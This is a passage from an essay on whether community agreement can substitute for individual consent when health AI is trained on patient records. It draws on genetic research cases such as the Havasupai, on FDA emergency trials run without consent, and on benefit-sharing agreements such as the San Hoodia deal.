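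Another project reached people whom the Indian test probably missed. *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026) gathered views on chatbots from users of American mental health services and from peer specialists, who draw on their own experience of illness to support others. Many users of these services live with poverty, unstable housing and low literacy, which make it harder to join a design project. Feedback from both groups led to design recommendations. Outside health, *MonitrLLM* (2026) proposes a system for communities to evaluate general models themselves, because red teaming is still done largely by experts, who test for the problems they think of.

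The Indian groups that run their own chatbots can act on the ratings by switching to a model that people prefer. But when someone at home asks a general chatbot about a rash, only the company that owns the chatbot can change its answers.

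## Can a community's agreement work like consent?

Were and colleagues compare choosing a community's representatives with "some consent scenarios". The comparison draws on two bodies of work. The Canadian bioethicist Charles Weijer and several co-authors argued that research can harm a community as well as its members, so communities need protections of their own. Researchers running HIV prevention trials involved local people in explaining the trials and recruiting participants. In both cases, the community's agreement supplemented individual consent. Developers who train a model on old hospital records usually don't ask the patients, so they would have only the community's agreement.

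### Different protections for different communities

In *Protecting Communities in Research*, Weijer (1999) dates the question to the late 1980s, when scientists from richer countries were running studies in poorer ones and had to decide whose ethical standards applied. Genetics made it more pressing, because a study of some members of a tribe can reveal facts about the rest. In *A Critical Appraisal of Protections for Aboriginal Communities in Biomedical Research*, Weijer and Anderson (2002) judged the Belmont Report's three principles (respect for persons, doing good while avoiding harm, and justice) inadequate for such research and proposed adding a fourth, respect for communities.

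In *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research*, Weijer and Emanuel (2000) proposed a procedure for deciding which protections suit which types of community. Researchers list the features of communities that matter for research, sort communities into types by those features, and list the protections they could offer. They then work out which features each protection depends on and match protections to types. Community consent, for example, requires somebody entitled to give it. Researchers would consult some communities and also seek their consent, only consult others, and add nothing to the usual protections for the rest.

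Weijer and Miller (2004), in *Protecting Communities in Pharmacogenetic and Pharmacogenomic Research*, took the same approach to racial and ethnic groups in research on how genes affect response to medicines. They wanted researchers to protect and empower these groups, but did not think every study needs a group's consent or even consultation. The table applies the scheme to a hypothetical developer who wants health records from four groups.

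| Group | Who could agree on its behalf | Protection that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens of the Navajo Nation | The Nation's government | Consent and consultation |
| Residents of Peel region | No obvious body, though the public health department can bring residents together | Consultation |
| People with diabetes | Nobody, though patient organisations can advise | Consultation |
| Patients a hospital records as "other" | Nobody | Nothing beyond the protections for individuals |

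Patients recorded as "other" may need more protection than anyone else in the table, because a developer cannot easily tell how well the model works for them. However high their risk, the scheme gives them no extra protection because they have no spokesperson, so their protection has to come from testing the model.

### Consent in three stages

*A model designed to enhance informed consent* (Woodsong and Karim, 2005) draws on studies by the NIH-funded HIV Prevention Trials Network. Its framework covers the individual and the community before, during and after enrolment. Woodsong, who worked on trials of gels that women could use to prevent HIV infection, explained the practical side in an interview, *Here or abroad, informed consent is still a process* (2005).

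Before anyone enrols, researchers find out who has a stake in the study and who, such as a village chief or a hospital director, must give them permission to enter the community. Community advisers help them translate documents and plan how to explain the study. In some African communities, women expected to ask their husbands before joining, so the researchers prepared materials for men as well.

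During enrolment, staff show people what the trial involves. In one study, rumours spread that the five "vials" of blood were Coke bottles, so staff showed people the real tubes. To explain a placebo, staff can offer two glasses of orange juice, one enriched with vitamins, and point out that nobody can taste the difference. Where people do not know coin tosses, drawing straws may explain random assignment better.

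After enrolment, staff quiz participants from time to time, because people forget. Staff also listen for rumours. When researchers in another study measured children, a rumour spread that the measurements were for coffins.

Chiefs, husbands and advisers can affect whether a woman hears about a trial, but only she can agree to take part. Woodsong insisted on this, partly because some women wanted to use the gel without telling their husbands. Researchers therefore need the chief's permission to work in the village as well as the consent of each woman, who can refuse even if the chief is in favour. Patients whose old records are used to train an AI model usually have no chance to refuse.

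Involving the community also helps researchers recruit participants. Trials in KwaZulu-Natal that followed Woodsong's model trained 50 participants as peer educators, according to *Experiences in conducting multiple community-based HIV prevention trials among women in KwaZulu-Natal*. These women taught their neighbours about HIV and helped with recruitment. Someone who recruits for a trial may not be the best person to explain the reasons for declining to join.

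### Did people understand better?

The fullest account of such a process comes from a trial of another HIV prevention gel in Mwanza, Tanzania. It enrolled 1,146 women who worked in bars, restaurants and guesthouses or sold food and alcohol. *How informed is consent in vulnerable populations* (Vallely, Lees and colleagues, 2010) describes how women elected representatives for 78 clusters of workplaces and for each of the city's ten study wards, with a citywide committee above them. An earlier study there had lost many women in its early months, and the researchers suspected that misunderstandings were partly to blame, so committee members helped them design a picture flipchart.

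Staff tested the women on three messages at six clinic visits and corrected any wrong answers on the spot. Interviewers separately talked to a random sample after 4, 24 and 52 weeks, 256 interviews in all. In 77% of these interviews, the woman knew that the gel might not protect her from HIV. In 82% she knew that condoms would, and in 93% that she had to stop using the gel if she became pregnant. These percentages did not clearly decline over the year.

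These are good results for a difficult subject, but in nearly a quarter of the interviews the woman had not understood the most important warning. The trial also had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the elected representatives, the flipchart or the repeated testing produced the results. Vallely and colleagues suggest that the trust built by the project's free sexual health care may have encouraged some women to think that everything in the trial was for their own benefit. If so, community involvement could make people more willing to join without making them better informed.

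Guarino, Elbourne and colleagues (2006) tested a much smaller change in a randomised trial, *Consumer involvement in consent document development*. They randomly assigned 20 US medical centres in a study of Gulf War veterans' illnesses to use either a consent form written by the investigators or one developed by a group of potential participants. The 1,092 participants rated their own understanding on a scale from 0 to 1, and average ratings for the two forms never differed by more than about 0.02. Similar proportions of people refused to join. However, the group had not suggested dramatic changes to the form, so the trial provides little evidence about what a longer process could achieve.

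Cochrane's *Consumer involvement in the development of healthcare policy and research*, a review of randomised trials, found that patient leaflets were more readable and informative when patients helped to write them. Patients could help hospitals explain a sepsis alert in the same way. This would not help people whose records were used to train the alert years earlier, because they were never given a leaflet.

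### From a trial to a set of records

Were and colleagues do not explain how to get from trials like these to a model that learned from patients whom nobody asked. The argument would have to run roughly like this:

1. People whom a project puts at risk should have a say in it.
2. Developers often cannot ask every person whose records they use.
3. A representative can stand in for those people.
4. So a representative's agreement can do the work of their consent.

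The conclusion needs all three of the assumptions above it, and each of them holds only in part.

### The Havasupai blood samples

Individual consent did not give everyone at risk a say in the case of the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989 some of them asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, why diabetes was becoming more common in the tribe. He brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, according to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*. The tribal council authorised a study of diabetes in May 1990, and the researchers took blood from members over the next four years.

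Accounts of the paperwork differ. In one, about 400 members signed a form that allowed research on "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* quotes the same form but says the researchers never sought written consent. *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* reports that the university's ethics board had approved studies of both diabetes and schizophrenia.

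The researchers did not find the genetic link to diabetes they were looking for. They and others then used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migrations of the tribe's ancestors. Carletta Tilousi, a tribe member, learned of this at a dissertation presentation in 2003, and the tribe sued in 2004. The geneticist has said she had permission for wider studies, according to History News Network's *Indian Tribe Wins Fight to Limit Research of Its DNA*.

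The case ended in April 2010. Inside Higher Ed reported that the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 tribe members and that university officials denied wrongdoing. In a joint statement, the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) said the board and the university had formally apologised. The tribe got its samples back, and the two sides agreed to work together on health and education, including looking for money to build a clinic.

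Part of the complaint was a failure of consent that a narrower form might have prevented. But even if every donor had understood the broad form and signed it willingly, findings about inbreeding or schizophrenia would still have reflected on members who never gave blood, and the migration research contradicted traditional stories that belonged to the whole tribe. No donor could accept those risks for everyone else. The council was better placed to do so, but it had authorised research on diabetes, and the researchers did not go back to it about the other studies.

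Research on records can have similar effects. US rules generally exempt data from oversight once researchers have removed the details that identify individuals. But the results can still stigmatise a group if its name stays attached, as *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out. Natri (2024), in *Toward Justice and Community Empowerment in Genomics Studies on Sensitive Traits*, traces calls for community partnership in genetics to the mid-1990s, when people were becoming more aware that such research affects participants' families and communities too.

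People at risk therefore have a good claim to be heard, but being heard gives them less power than consent would. For example, people who live near a proposed factory can object at a public hearing, but a planning authority may still approve it. A community needs some further authority to have a right to refuse.

### Juengst's case against group gatekeepers

The American bioethicist Eric Juengst doubted that groups could use a right to give or refuse permission for research. His paper *Groups as gatekeepers to genomic research* (1998) considers the populations that geneticists actually study, which he calls demes. A deme is roughly a group of people whose ancestors mostly had children with one another. He argues that researchers cannot identify a deme until they have done the research, so they cannot ask its permission first. He also denies that a deme has any moral standing.

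Researchers could instead seek approval from a recognised social group that roughly matches the deme. Juengst thinks this would be unfair to the group, because it would become publicly associated with the results and its approval could not protect it from the consequences. He suggests that individuals should look after the interests of the groups they care about when deciding whether to take part, and that scientists should warn them to do so.

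*Group identity and human diversity* discusses what it would mean for a group's permission to be informed or voluntary, and whether a group could withdraw. It also predicts that demands for group permission will spread from genetics to the rest of medicine.

His point about demes applies rather well to AI. A sepsis model might do badly for patients whose illness begins without a fever. These patients belong to every race, and nobody can identify them until a hospital compares the model's scores with patients' outcomes. Getting permission from Black or Hispanic representatives beforehand would not help them.

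The objection is weaker against a tribe. The Havasupai had a council, a membership roll and a shared history before geneticists studied them. *Group Risks, Risks to Groups, and Group Engagement in Genetics Research* (2007) distinguishes harm that individuals suffer because they belong to a group from harm to a "structured" group, which has an organisation and interests of its own. A tribe can suffer both. A bad model can hurt many of the people in a racial category, but the category has no organisation to harm. The distinction therefore supports asking a tribe for consent, but not letting anyone consent for Asian Americans.

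BMJ's *Genetic research and the collective good* (2023) treats research participants and the people who may benefit as a single collective, which decides what counts as its own good and helps govern the research. That could work for patients with a rare disease who build their own registry, but it is harder to imagine for everyone who has been admitted to hospital.

Juengst's own solution also depends on somebody asking the individuals. If nobody asks patients about their records, no researcher warns them and they have no opportunity to protect a group they care about. His criticism of group permission may be sound, but for most health models nobody asks the individuals either.

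### Asking everyone whose records train a model

Regulators allow some emergency trials to enrol patients who are too ill to consent, after researchers consult the local community. Most patients whose records train a model could give or refuse consent, but their number makes it hard to ask them all. Epic's Curiosity models learned from the records of 118 million people, drawn from a database of more than 300 million. Some have since died or moved, and the records no longer carry their names. Health services can contact people on a huge scale, as the NHS did with its care.data leaflet, though many may not notice or reply. Asking patients for consent is therefore often possible, but it would be slow, expensive and incomplete.

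In *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them* (2023), the American law professor Barbara Evans warns that asking for consent can be a mistake even where it is possible, because consent rules could bias the data that medical AI learns from and so make care less fair. For example, a hospital might have 10,000 records, 1,000 of them from a minority group. If 80% of the other patients consent but only 40% of the minority do, the developer gets 7,200 records from the majority and 400 from the minority, whose share falls from 10% to about 5%.

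Developers can partly correct for this by giving the 400 records more weight, but they cannot correct for differences between the people who agreed and those who refused. If patients who distrust the hospital arrive later and sicker, and also refuse to share their records, the model will be trained mostly on minority patients who came early. Its predictions may then be wrong for those who refused, because their records were not in the training data.

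Evans also objects that consent protects privacy badly. Researchers can study people similar to a patient who opted out and infer facts about that patient from the results. She would rather impose strong duties of care on whoever holds the data, an older idea in medical law. She notes a federal commission's 1977 finding that medical researchers routinely used patients' records without asking.

Her concern about bias is plausible, but consent rules can hardly be the main cause of unfair models in the United States, where hospitals can already use records in many ways without consent. In *The HIPAA Privacy Rule at Age 25*, an article about the main federal rule on medical privacy, Evans writes that current tools still tend to work better for white men treated at leading academic hospitals, and she blames this partly on institutions that hesitate to share their data. The software that Obermeyer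 and colleagues examined was unfair because it predicted costs, and more records would not have fixed that. Explaining a scheme badly can also distort data, as the many opt-outs from care.data suggest.

Franklin Miller, an NIH bioethicist whom Evans quotes, accepted that seeking consent can bias research or make it impossible, but held that these facts alone do not justify going without it. Evans thinks this puts individual choice above every other value, including fair treatment for the patients whom a biased model would harm.

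She also concedes to her critics that the protections US law offers in place of consent are weak, though she argues that using records without consent is not wrong in itself. An NIH project that is assembling hospital data for AI supported her article, so she has an interest in the wider access she favors, though she also proposes stronger safeguards. Community representatives might be more useful for checking whether the hospital and the developer are keeping their promises about the data than for giving consent. Checking does not require them to know what every patient would have chosen.

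Replacing individual consent with a community's decision would not necessarily give developers more balanced data. A developer could receive nearly all members' records if the community's government agrees, without the gaps that individual refusals leave, but would receive none if the government refuses.

### One patient's wishes and a whole people's

When a patient is unconscious, doctors often ask a close relative to decide based on what the patient would have wanted. That question usually has an answer, and someone who has known the patient for forty years has a fair chance of getting it right. A community's representative represents many people who want different things, so there may be no single answer.

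Navajo opinion on genetic research shows the difficulty of treating a community's decision as its members' consent. In April 2002, after consulting tribal leaders, traditional healers and Navajo people with scientific training, a committee of the Navajo Nation's government stopped genetic studies within the Nation's jurisdiction until it had suitable rules. In *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, Claw, Dundas and colleagues (2021) analysed a 2018–2019 survey of 690 Navajo people and found that 63% had not heard of the ban. Thirty-six percent wanted to lift it, 18% wanted to keep it and 46% were not sure.

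The percentages are rough because the researchers found most respondents at public meetings and by going from house to house, and people living on Navajo land were overrepresented. But nobody could have reported a common wish on behalf of the Navajo, the way a relative reports a patient's wishes, because many people did not yet know what they wanted.

The ban still applies, because a government's authority comes from its laws and elections, not from guessing what each citizen wants. About 80% of respondents thought it important for the tribe to oversee genetic research, far more than agreed about the ban. People can accept a body's right to decide while disagreeing with its decision, but hardly any racial group has a body with that right.

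Tribal nations have authority over research, and many use it. Beans, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection*, count 574 federally recognised tribes with about two million enrolled citizens. Some have research codes and their own ethics boards. A study of 26 tribes found that they regulate research mainly through legislation and policy, according to *A systematic review of responsible stewardship of research and health data*. Writers on Indigenous data would extend this authority to health AI. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence in digital health for Indigenous populations* argues for Indigenous control over the data that AI systems use and generate.

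A tribe's authority to approve research is less clear away from tribal land, where about 71% of tribal citizens live. Beans and colleagues brought together 36 people with experience of research in Native communities to discuss who should approve studies there, but they did not agree on a rule. Many argued that a tribe's duty to its members extends beyond its border, and that a few people's participation can expose information about everyone in the tribe. But a seriously ill citizen in Seattle who wants to join a study might reasonably resent a refusal from a council hundreds of miles away.

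In 2019, All of Us, an NIH programme building a health database to represent the whole country, convened an advisory group on working with American Indian and Alaska Native communities. Critics doubted that this was adequate consultation, according to *Health technology design considerations specific to Indigenous Data Sovereignty and implementation science*. Advisers can describe what tribes are likely to want, but the power to consent remains with 574 separate tribal governments, and a patient's hospital record may not show which of them to ask.

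### Taking records back out of a model

A person who consents to research can normally withdraw. The Havasupai got their blood samples back, but a trained model contains no separate sample that could be returned to a patient. Deleting a patient's record from the database after training does not change the model.

In the sepsis model, removing one record could change an early decision tree and, through it, all the later trees that correct its errors. The surest way to remove the record's influence is to retrain the model without it and replace the old version in every hospital that uses it. That might be manageable for a small model trained at one hospital, but it could be very expensive for a model trained on billions of medical events. When developers train on records without names, they may also be unable to find the ones somebody wants removed.

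Jaiswal and colleagues avoided these problems by deleting their autism model, which was easier because nobody was relying on it for care yet. A developer whose model runs in hundreds of hospitals would be much more reluctant to delete it.

Withdrawal can also hurt the community that withdraws. A model retrained without the community's data will have learned less about patients like its members, and it may predict their illnesses less accurately. A tribe that runs its own clinics can refuse to use the model there, but its citizens will still encounter it in other hospitals.

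Communities therefore have the most control before training starts. A tribal government could agree to one named use for a fixed period and require the developer to get approval for any new purpose or version. Under such terms, the Arizona researchers would have needed the Havasupai council's approval before using samples collected for diabetes research to study schizophrenia.

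## What happened when emergency trials used consultation in place of consent?

A patient whose heart has stopped cannot consent to join a trial, and relatives rarely arrive in time to decide. Since 1996, US regulators have let researchers enrol such patients without consent if they consult the community beforehand and meet other conditions. This is the closest legal precedent for seeking a community's views when nobody can ask the individuals.

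### The conditions

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, described the rule as a "narrow exception" in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II* (1996). The current text is in the government's online code of regulations, under eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. An ethics board may approve a trial without consent only if:

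- the patients' lives are in danger and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory;
- the patients are too ill to consent, treatment must start before researchers can ask a legal representative, and nobody can tell in advance who will need it;
- the treatment might benefit the patients directly, and its risks are reasonable given their condition;
- the trial would be impracticable if researchers had to get consent.

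These conditions exclude a lot of emergency research. According to *Pain Management Research in Prehospital Settings*, paramedics testing a ketamine nasal spray for pain after an injury could not use the exception because their patients were not in danger of dying.

Before the trial starts, researchers who qualify to run it without prior consent must publicise its risks and expected benefits. They must also consult representatives of the communities where it will run and from which the patients will come. During the trial, they must still try to reach each patient's legal representative while there is time to treat the patient. If they cannot find one, they must try to give a family member the chance to object. As soon as they can, they must tell the patient or family about the trial and let them leave it. An independent committee monitors the results.

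The ethics board decides whether to approve a trial, and the rule does not stop it from approving one that most of the people consulted opposed. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* therefore overstates the community's power when it says that "in essence the community 'consents'". *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* points out that regulators also did not clearly define the purpose of consultation.

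### Finding people to consult

Public meetings are the traditional method, and attendance varies widely. *Community meetings for emergency research community consultation* (Longfield, Morris and colleagues, 2008) surveyed 150 people who attended three meetings in the San Antonio area about PolyHeme, an experimental blood substitute. At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, nobody came to the first public meeting about a trial of sedatives for critically ill patients. The researchers relied instead on four focus groups with 27 people in all, according to *Community Consultation for Planned Emergent Use Research* (Smischney, Pannu and colleagues, 2018). Members of three groups had ties to the clinic. The fourth group, at another local health provider, was more sceptical of research.

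Social media reaches far more people, but few of them respond. Stephens, Carroll-Ledbetter and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Media-Based Approach for an Exception From Informed Consent Trial*, studied the campaign for a trial of a blood-clotting treatment at 52 US trauma centres. Facebook and Instagram advertisements reached 11.8 million people, and 17,206 filled in at least part of a survey. At the typical site, the advertisements reached about 210,000 people and 38 attended the online forums. The web page on how to opt out had 12 views, and the page explaining research without consent had nine. Across all 52 sites, four people opted out. Hardly anyone had opened the page on how to opt out, so this low number is poor evidence that people accepted the trial.

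A more recent trial compared two common sedatives, ketamine and etomidate, in 2,365 patients who needed a breathing tube. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice for Intubation* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the trial's six hospitals consulted people. Staff surveyed 789 patients and relatives in person, including in hospital waiting rooms, and 26% of those surveyed were Black. Another 156 people attended nine town halls, and 82 joined small panels, mostly of people who had been through critical illness or had a relative who had. Consultation and publicity cost about $18,800 and took about 139 staff hours per hospital, excluding work by the coordinating centre. Of those surveyed, 92% "agreed with or were indifferent to" enrolment without consent. Because this figure combines the two answers, it doesn't show how many agreed.

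### Who was enrolled

The main review of these trials, *A Systematic Review Of The Food And Drug Administration's 'Exception From Informed Consent' Pathway* (Feldman, Hey and Kesselheim, 2018), covered all 41 trials in the FDA's files over two decades, with 46,964 patients in the US and Canada. Researchers enrolled 96% of them without consent. Fewer than 1% withdrew before researchers measured the main outcome, although many may have been unconscious or dead by then.

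At US sites, 29% of patients whose race was known were Black, compared with 13% of the US population. Race was missing for more than a quarter of US patients, but even if none of them was Black, the Black share would be 21% (5,064 of 23,833).

Trials can enrol only people who have the emergency and reach a participating hospital, so comparing enrolment with the national population can't show whether researchers singled out Black patients. One possible explanation for the high share of Black participants, reported in *African-American enrollment disproportionately high in no-consent trials* (Fellows, 2018), is that the trials run at large academic hospitals that treat many Black patients. Black Americans also have higher rates of cardiac arrest and gunshot injury than white Americans. If 17% of the people living around the trial hospitals were Black and they had these emergencies at twice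 the rate of everyone else, they would make up 29% of eligible patients (0.34 ÷ 1.17). A trial that enrolled everyone eligible would then match the figure in the review even if its staff showed no bias.

The right comparison for enrolled patients is therefore with eligible patients at the same hospitals. Finding out whether researchers run too many trials in Black areas would require a separate comparison, between patients at trial hospitals and everyone in the country with the same emergency. The review made neither comparison, so its 29% is a good reason to investigate but does not prove unfair selection.

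Brown, in *Racial Disparities Persist in Human Subjects Research*, compares the Black share of participants in emergency trials with the share in ordinary trials, which she puts at 5%, and asks whether the Black patients in emergency trials would have agreed to take part. Fellows quotes an FDA figure of 14% for all trials, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Refusal may not explain much of the gap. *Are Racial and Ethnic Minorities Less Willing to Participate in Health Research?* found that, in three studies that tested no treatment, Black people agreed to take part almost as often as white people (82.2% against 83.5%). But joining those studies was much less demanding than joining an emergency drug trial.

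### Who was consulted

The rule requires researchers to consult the communities from which patients will come, so the people surveyed should resemble the likely patients. Some groups may have been enrolled more often because they have more emergencies, but that does not justify surveying a different mix of people.

The people surveyed about emergency trials differed in race and sex from the trials' patients. *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) collected the surveys that researchers had sent to the FDA for 27 of 41 trials, with 42,448 respondents. Black people made up 16.7% of US respondents but 29.3% of US patients. Men made up 43% of respondents but 66% of patients. Researchers had sometimes weighted their results to match the general population by sex, but never by race.

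Survey groups with a higher share of Black respondents were also less supportive. For every 10-percentage-point increase in that share, the odds of approving of research without consent in principle were 30% lower, which would reduce the overall approval rate from 58% to about 50%. The odds of approving of the trial in their community were only 13% lower, which would reduce the rate from 86.5% to about 85%. These are differences between groups, so they do not show how individual Black respondents answered.

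The wording of the question mattered more than who answered it:

| Question | Approval in the FDA's files | Approval in the trauma trial |
|---|---|---|
| Should this trial take place in your community? | 86.5% | 88.0% |
| Would you be willing to be enrolled yourself? | 73.0% | 60.6% |
| Would you accept it for a family member? | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| Do you approve of research without consent in principle? | 58.4% | Not reported |

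A researcher who asks only the first question can report overwhelming support, even though many of the same people would not want to be in the trial. When people in the trauma survey were asked why they were concerned, 38% answered that patients should not lose the right to consent. Stephens and colleagues suggest that these people misunderstood the question or that it was badly worded, but they may equally have understood it and objected.

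A survey also hides options that it does not offer. Powers, Shore and colleagues (2019), in *Public Deliberation as a Novel Method for an Exception From Informed Consent Community Consultation*, held eight discussions with 102 people, 47% of them Black, about a drug for injured children that has to be given within three hours. After a briefing, participants voted on when doctors could enrol a child:

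- 55% wanted doctors to try to reach a parent first and enrol the child if they failed.
- 32% wanted doctors to enrol the child at once.
- 13% wanted enrolment only with a parent's consent.

Discussion also led twelve people to switch their vote, ten of them from trying to reach a parent to immediate enrolment. The most popular option was close to what the federal rule requires, which is some evidence that the rule reflects what informed people want.

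### Did consultation do its job?

Dickert and Sugarman (2005), in *Ethical goals of community consultation in research*, proposed four goals for judging consultation: better protection, greater benefit, legitimacy and shared responsibility. The emergency trials did best on protection, though mostly by improving how researchers communicated with patients and families. In the sedative trial, the panels' suggestions led to clearer documents and changed how staff approached families. The Mayo focus groups suggested using radio and television stations that served immigrants.

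The Mayo participants also wanted patients who objected afterwards to be able to remove their data, which the researchers had not asked about. This conflicted with FDA requirements and could have biased the results, because families of patients who died might withdraw more often than families of survivors. The researchers ended up letting patients refuse further procedures but kept the data already collected.

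Consultation did little to protect participants from unsafe or ineffective treatments. In *A Census of Clinical Trials Conducted Under the US Exception from Informed Consent Rule*, Snyder and Merz (2022) searched beyond the FDA's files and found 105 trials, including some that were planned or abandoned. Of the 68 full trials that had finished, 17 stopped early because the treatment was unsafe or unlikely to work. A committee monitoring the results can detect either problem, but a town hall cannot because it is held before the trial.

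The benefits to patients were also modest. Only two of the 24 trials designed to show that a new treatment was better succeeded, and many of the treatments had harmful effects, including more deaths. Future patients gain when doctors learn to avoid a useless treatment, but trials would provide this benefit without consultation.

Consultation has a poor record on legitimacy. It could make a decision more legitimate if researchers asked the people most likely to be affected and took their answers into account. But the surveys under-represented Black people and men, and the FDA has not specified how much approval is enough or how an ethics board should use the results. It requires proof of publicity to be filed, but not proof of consultation. Feldman and colleagues wanted the FDA to make researchers document any changes made in response to a community's concerns. Lewis and colleagues acted on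 many suggestions but did not count them, so it is impossible to tell how much influence participants had, even from this unusually detailed account.

Researchers shared responsibility most when they did more than the law required. In the sedative trial, six patients had full votes on the steering committee, alongside the investigators. In most consultations, participants gave their opinions, and researchers and ethics boards made the decisions.

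### From emergency patients to old records

The emergency rule depends on conditions that training AI on records does not meet, so these trials are not proof that the law accepts consultation instead of consent for that use.

| | Emergency trial | Training a model on past records |
|---|---|---|
| Why nobody asks the patient | The patient is too ill and treatment cannot wait | Asking everyone is slow, expensive and incomplete |
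| Risk to the patient | Immediate physical harm | Loss of privacy, or findings that stigmatise a group |
| Possible benefit to the patient | Survival or recovery | Usually none from the training itself |
| Duty to consult the community | Yes | Usually none |
| Duty to tell the patient afterwards | Yes, as soon as feasible | Usually none |

Research on records carries less physical risk, which is a reason to allow it more freely. US rules do so by letting an ethics board waive consent for minimal-risk research that would be impracticable without a waiver. Largent, Joffe and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials*, set out the conditions for a waiver, none of which requires consultation. They argue that researchers should consult communities anyway, partly because patients can spot problems that researchers miss. For example, a trial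 of longer kidney dialysis sessions stopped early because too few patients followed the longer schedule. Its researchers thought this was mainly because patients did not want to spend more time on dialysis than others at the same clinic, and that more consultation beforehand might have improved the design.

Their argument applies more directly to testing a finished model than to training one. If a hospital turned a sepsis alert on in some wards and off in others to compare the results, patients could not easily choose their group, and the alert could affect their treatment that day. Some would also be too ill to discuss it. The hospital could survey people in its waiting rooms about whether they would accept the test for themselves, and publish what it changed as a result.

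Hospitals using AI could also adopt the emergency trials' duty to tell patients afterwards. In a small trial of oestrogen for badly injured patients, researchers notified 47 of the 50 patients or their representatives, on average within a week, according to *Feasibility and experience of using exception from informed consent in a pilot study*. Of the other three, one died unidentified and two died with no known contact. A hospital using a sepsis alert could notify patients because it knows who nearly all of them are, though a developer working with nameless records could not.

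## What do communities gain, and is the exchange fair?

When developers train a model on old patient records, any benefit to the patients comes later, through the finished tool or an agreement to share its earnings, and it may go to their community instead of to them.

### What a community can get

A community gains most directly when a tool works well for its own members. In the Native-RISE project, a retrained model identified people at risk of suicide much more accurately than standard practice did. The people it flags benefit only if a clinical team then reaches them.

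A good treatment or tool also has to be available. Medical Brief's *US drug company shares profits with indigenous gene-donors* describes Variant Bio, a Seattle company that studies the DNA of populations other drug researchers have neglected, though the case does not involve an AI tool. The company's research in French Polynesia found that local people did not have the raised risk of a fatal reaction to a gout medicine seen in some Asian populations, which encouraged wider access to the medicine. Variant Bio has also offered partner communities its own future medicines at an affordable price, but this remains a promise until the company brings one to market.

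The company has already spent $100,000 on local health organisations, scholarships and conferences for Indigenous people, during a study of kidney disease and other metabolic disorders among Māori and other people of Pacific ancestry in New Zealand.

Communities may also gain skills and jobs. Meharry Medical College, a historically Black college in Nashville, runs a genetics programme funded by four drug companies. When it began, Regeneron (2023), one of the four, announced grants for research and teaching at Meharry and science programmes for schoolchildren. Two years later the college opened a DNA learning centre (Business Wire, 2025), so part of the training is now in place. Lasting jobs are harder to find. The Indian chatbot project, for example, paid local speakers for each question they wrote.

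Meharry's programme also offers some control over data. It aims to collect genetic material from 500,000 people of African descent, and a non-profit that Meharry launched will manage the data, according to Africanews (2023). That keeps the data with a Black institution, but not with the participants themselves. The Māori speakers who kept their recordings from companies had more direct control.

### Benefit sharing in genetics

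By 2000, private industry was spending more on genetic research than governments were. That year, the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation (HUGO), an international association of geneticists, issued its *Statement on Benefit Sharing*, which considered what companies owed to the people whose DNA they studied. It defined a benefit as a good that contributes to the well-being of a person or community. By this definition, a benefit is more than the absence of harm and need not be money.

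The committee distinguished three kinds of justice. Compensatory justice means giving people something in return for their contribution. Procedural justice means deciding on that return through an impartial process that includes everyone. Distributive justice means fair access to resources, regardless of who contributed. A hospital could pay every patient whose records it used and still fail on distributive justice if uninsured patients could not afford the resulting tool.

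The committee recommended that researchers discuss benefits with communities beforehand, thank participants and tell them the general results. It also recommended that benefits reach people who did not take part, and that companies give a share of their annual net profit, for example 1–3%, to health care or humanitarian work. But it did not want the prospect of benefits to induce people to join. A developer who follows this advice has to discuss benefits early without using them to recruit participants.

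The scheme suits a small tribe better than the patients in a hospital database. The committee itself noted that people with common conditions such as diabetes may not see themselves as a community. It expected the benefit for them to be affordable prevention or treatment.

### The San and Hoodia

The San of southern Africa chew the stem of Hoodia, a cactus-like plant, to suppress hunger and thirst on long hunts. South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR) patented the active ingredient without their knowledge and licensed it to Phytopharm, a British company, for use against obesity. The San campaigned for their rights in 2001, and in 2003 the CSIR agreed to give them 6% of its royalties and 8% of its milestone payments, which a licensee makes when development reaches set stages.

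By December 2010 the San had received about 500,000 rand (US$73,000), according to SciDev.Net's *San people's cactus drug dropped by Phytopharm* (2010). Their lawyer, Roger Chennells, had expected 12 million rand within three or four years. Pfizer and Unilever had both abandoned the plant, Unilever after its trials found adverse effects such as raised blood pressure, and Phytopharm had just handed back its rights. Nobody developed a commercial product, according to *The Rooibos Benefit Sharing Agreement* (Schroeder, Chennells and colleagues, 2019), so the San received milestone payments but no royalties. The money comes to about 66 US cents for each of roughly 111,000 San.

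The 6% was also smaller than it sounds, because it was a share of the CSIR's royalties, not of sales. If the CSIR had earned a 5% royalty on sales, the San would have received 0.3% of sales.

Later agreements avoided both problems. The company that makes Zembrin, an extract of another plant sold for anxiety and stress, pays 5% of its sales of the extract into a trust for the San, plus 1% for using a San logo. The San share the proceeds equally with two other communities. In 2019 the South African rooibos tea industry agreed to a levy of 1.5% on what processors pay for the unprocessed plant. The San and the Khoi, another Indigenous people with traditional knowledge of rooibos, each get half. People were already buying the tea, so the money did not depend on research succeeding.

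That agreement took nine years. South African law obliged the industry to share benefits, but the San Council had only one or two staff, and Chennells did most of the legal work unpaid. A patient group negotiating with an AI company would probably have similar difficulties. If it accepted a share of future income, it would also risk receiving little, as happened with Hoodia, because most experimental models never reach a patient.

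### Hospital data deals

Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, supplied a start-up with 2.8 million electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and took a stake in the company. As at the Royal Free, nobody told the patients, according to Anandan (2026), in *Your Records Trained the Algorithm. What Did You Get Back?*

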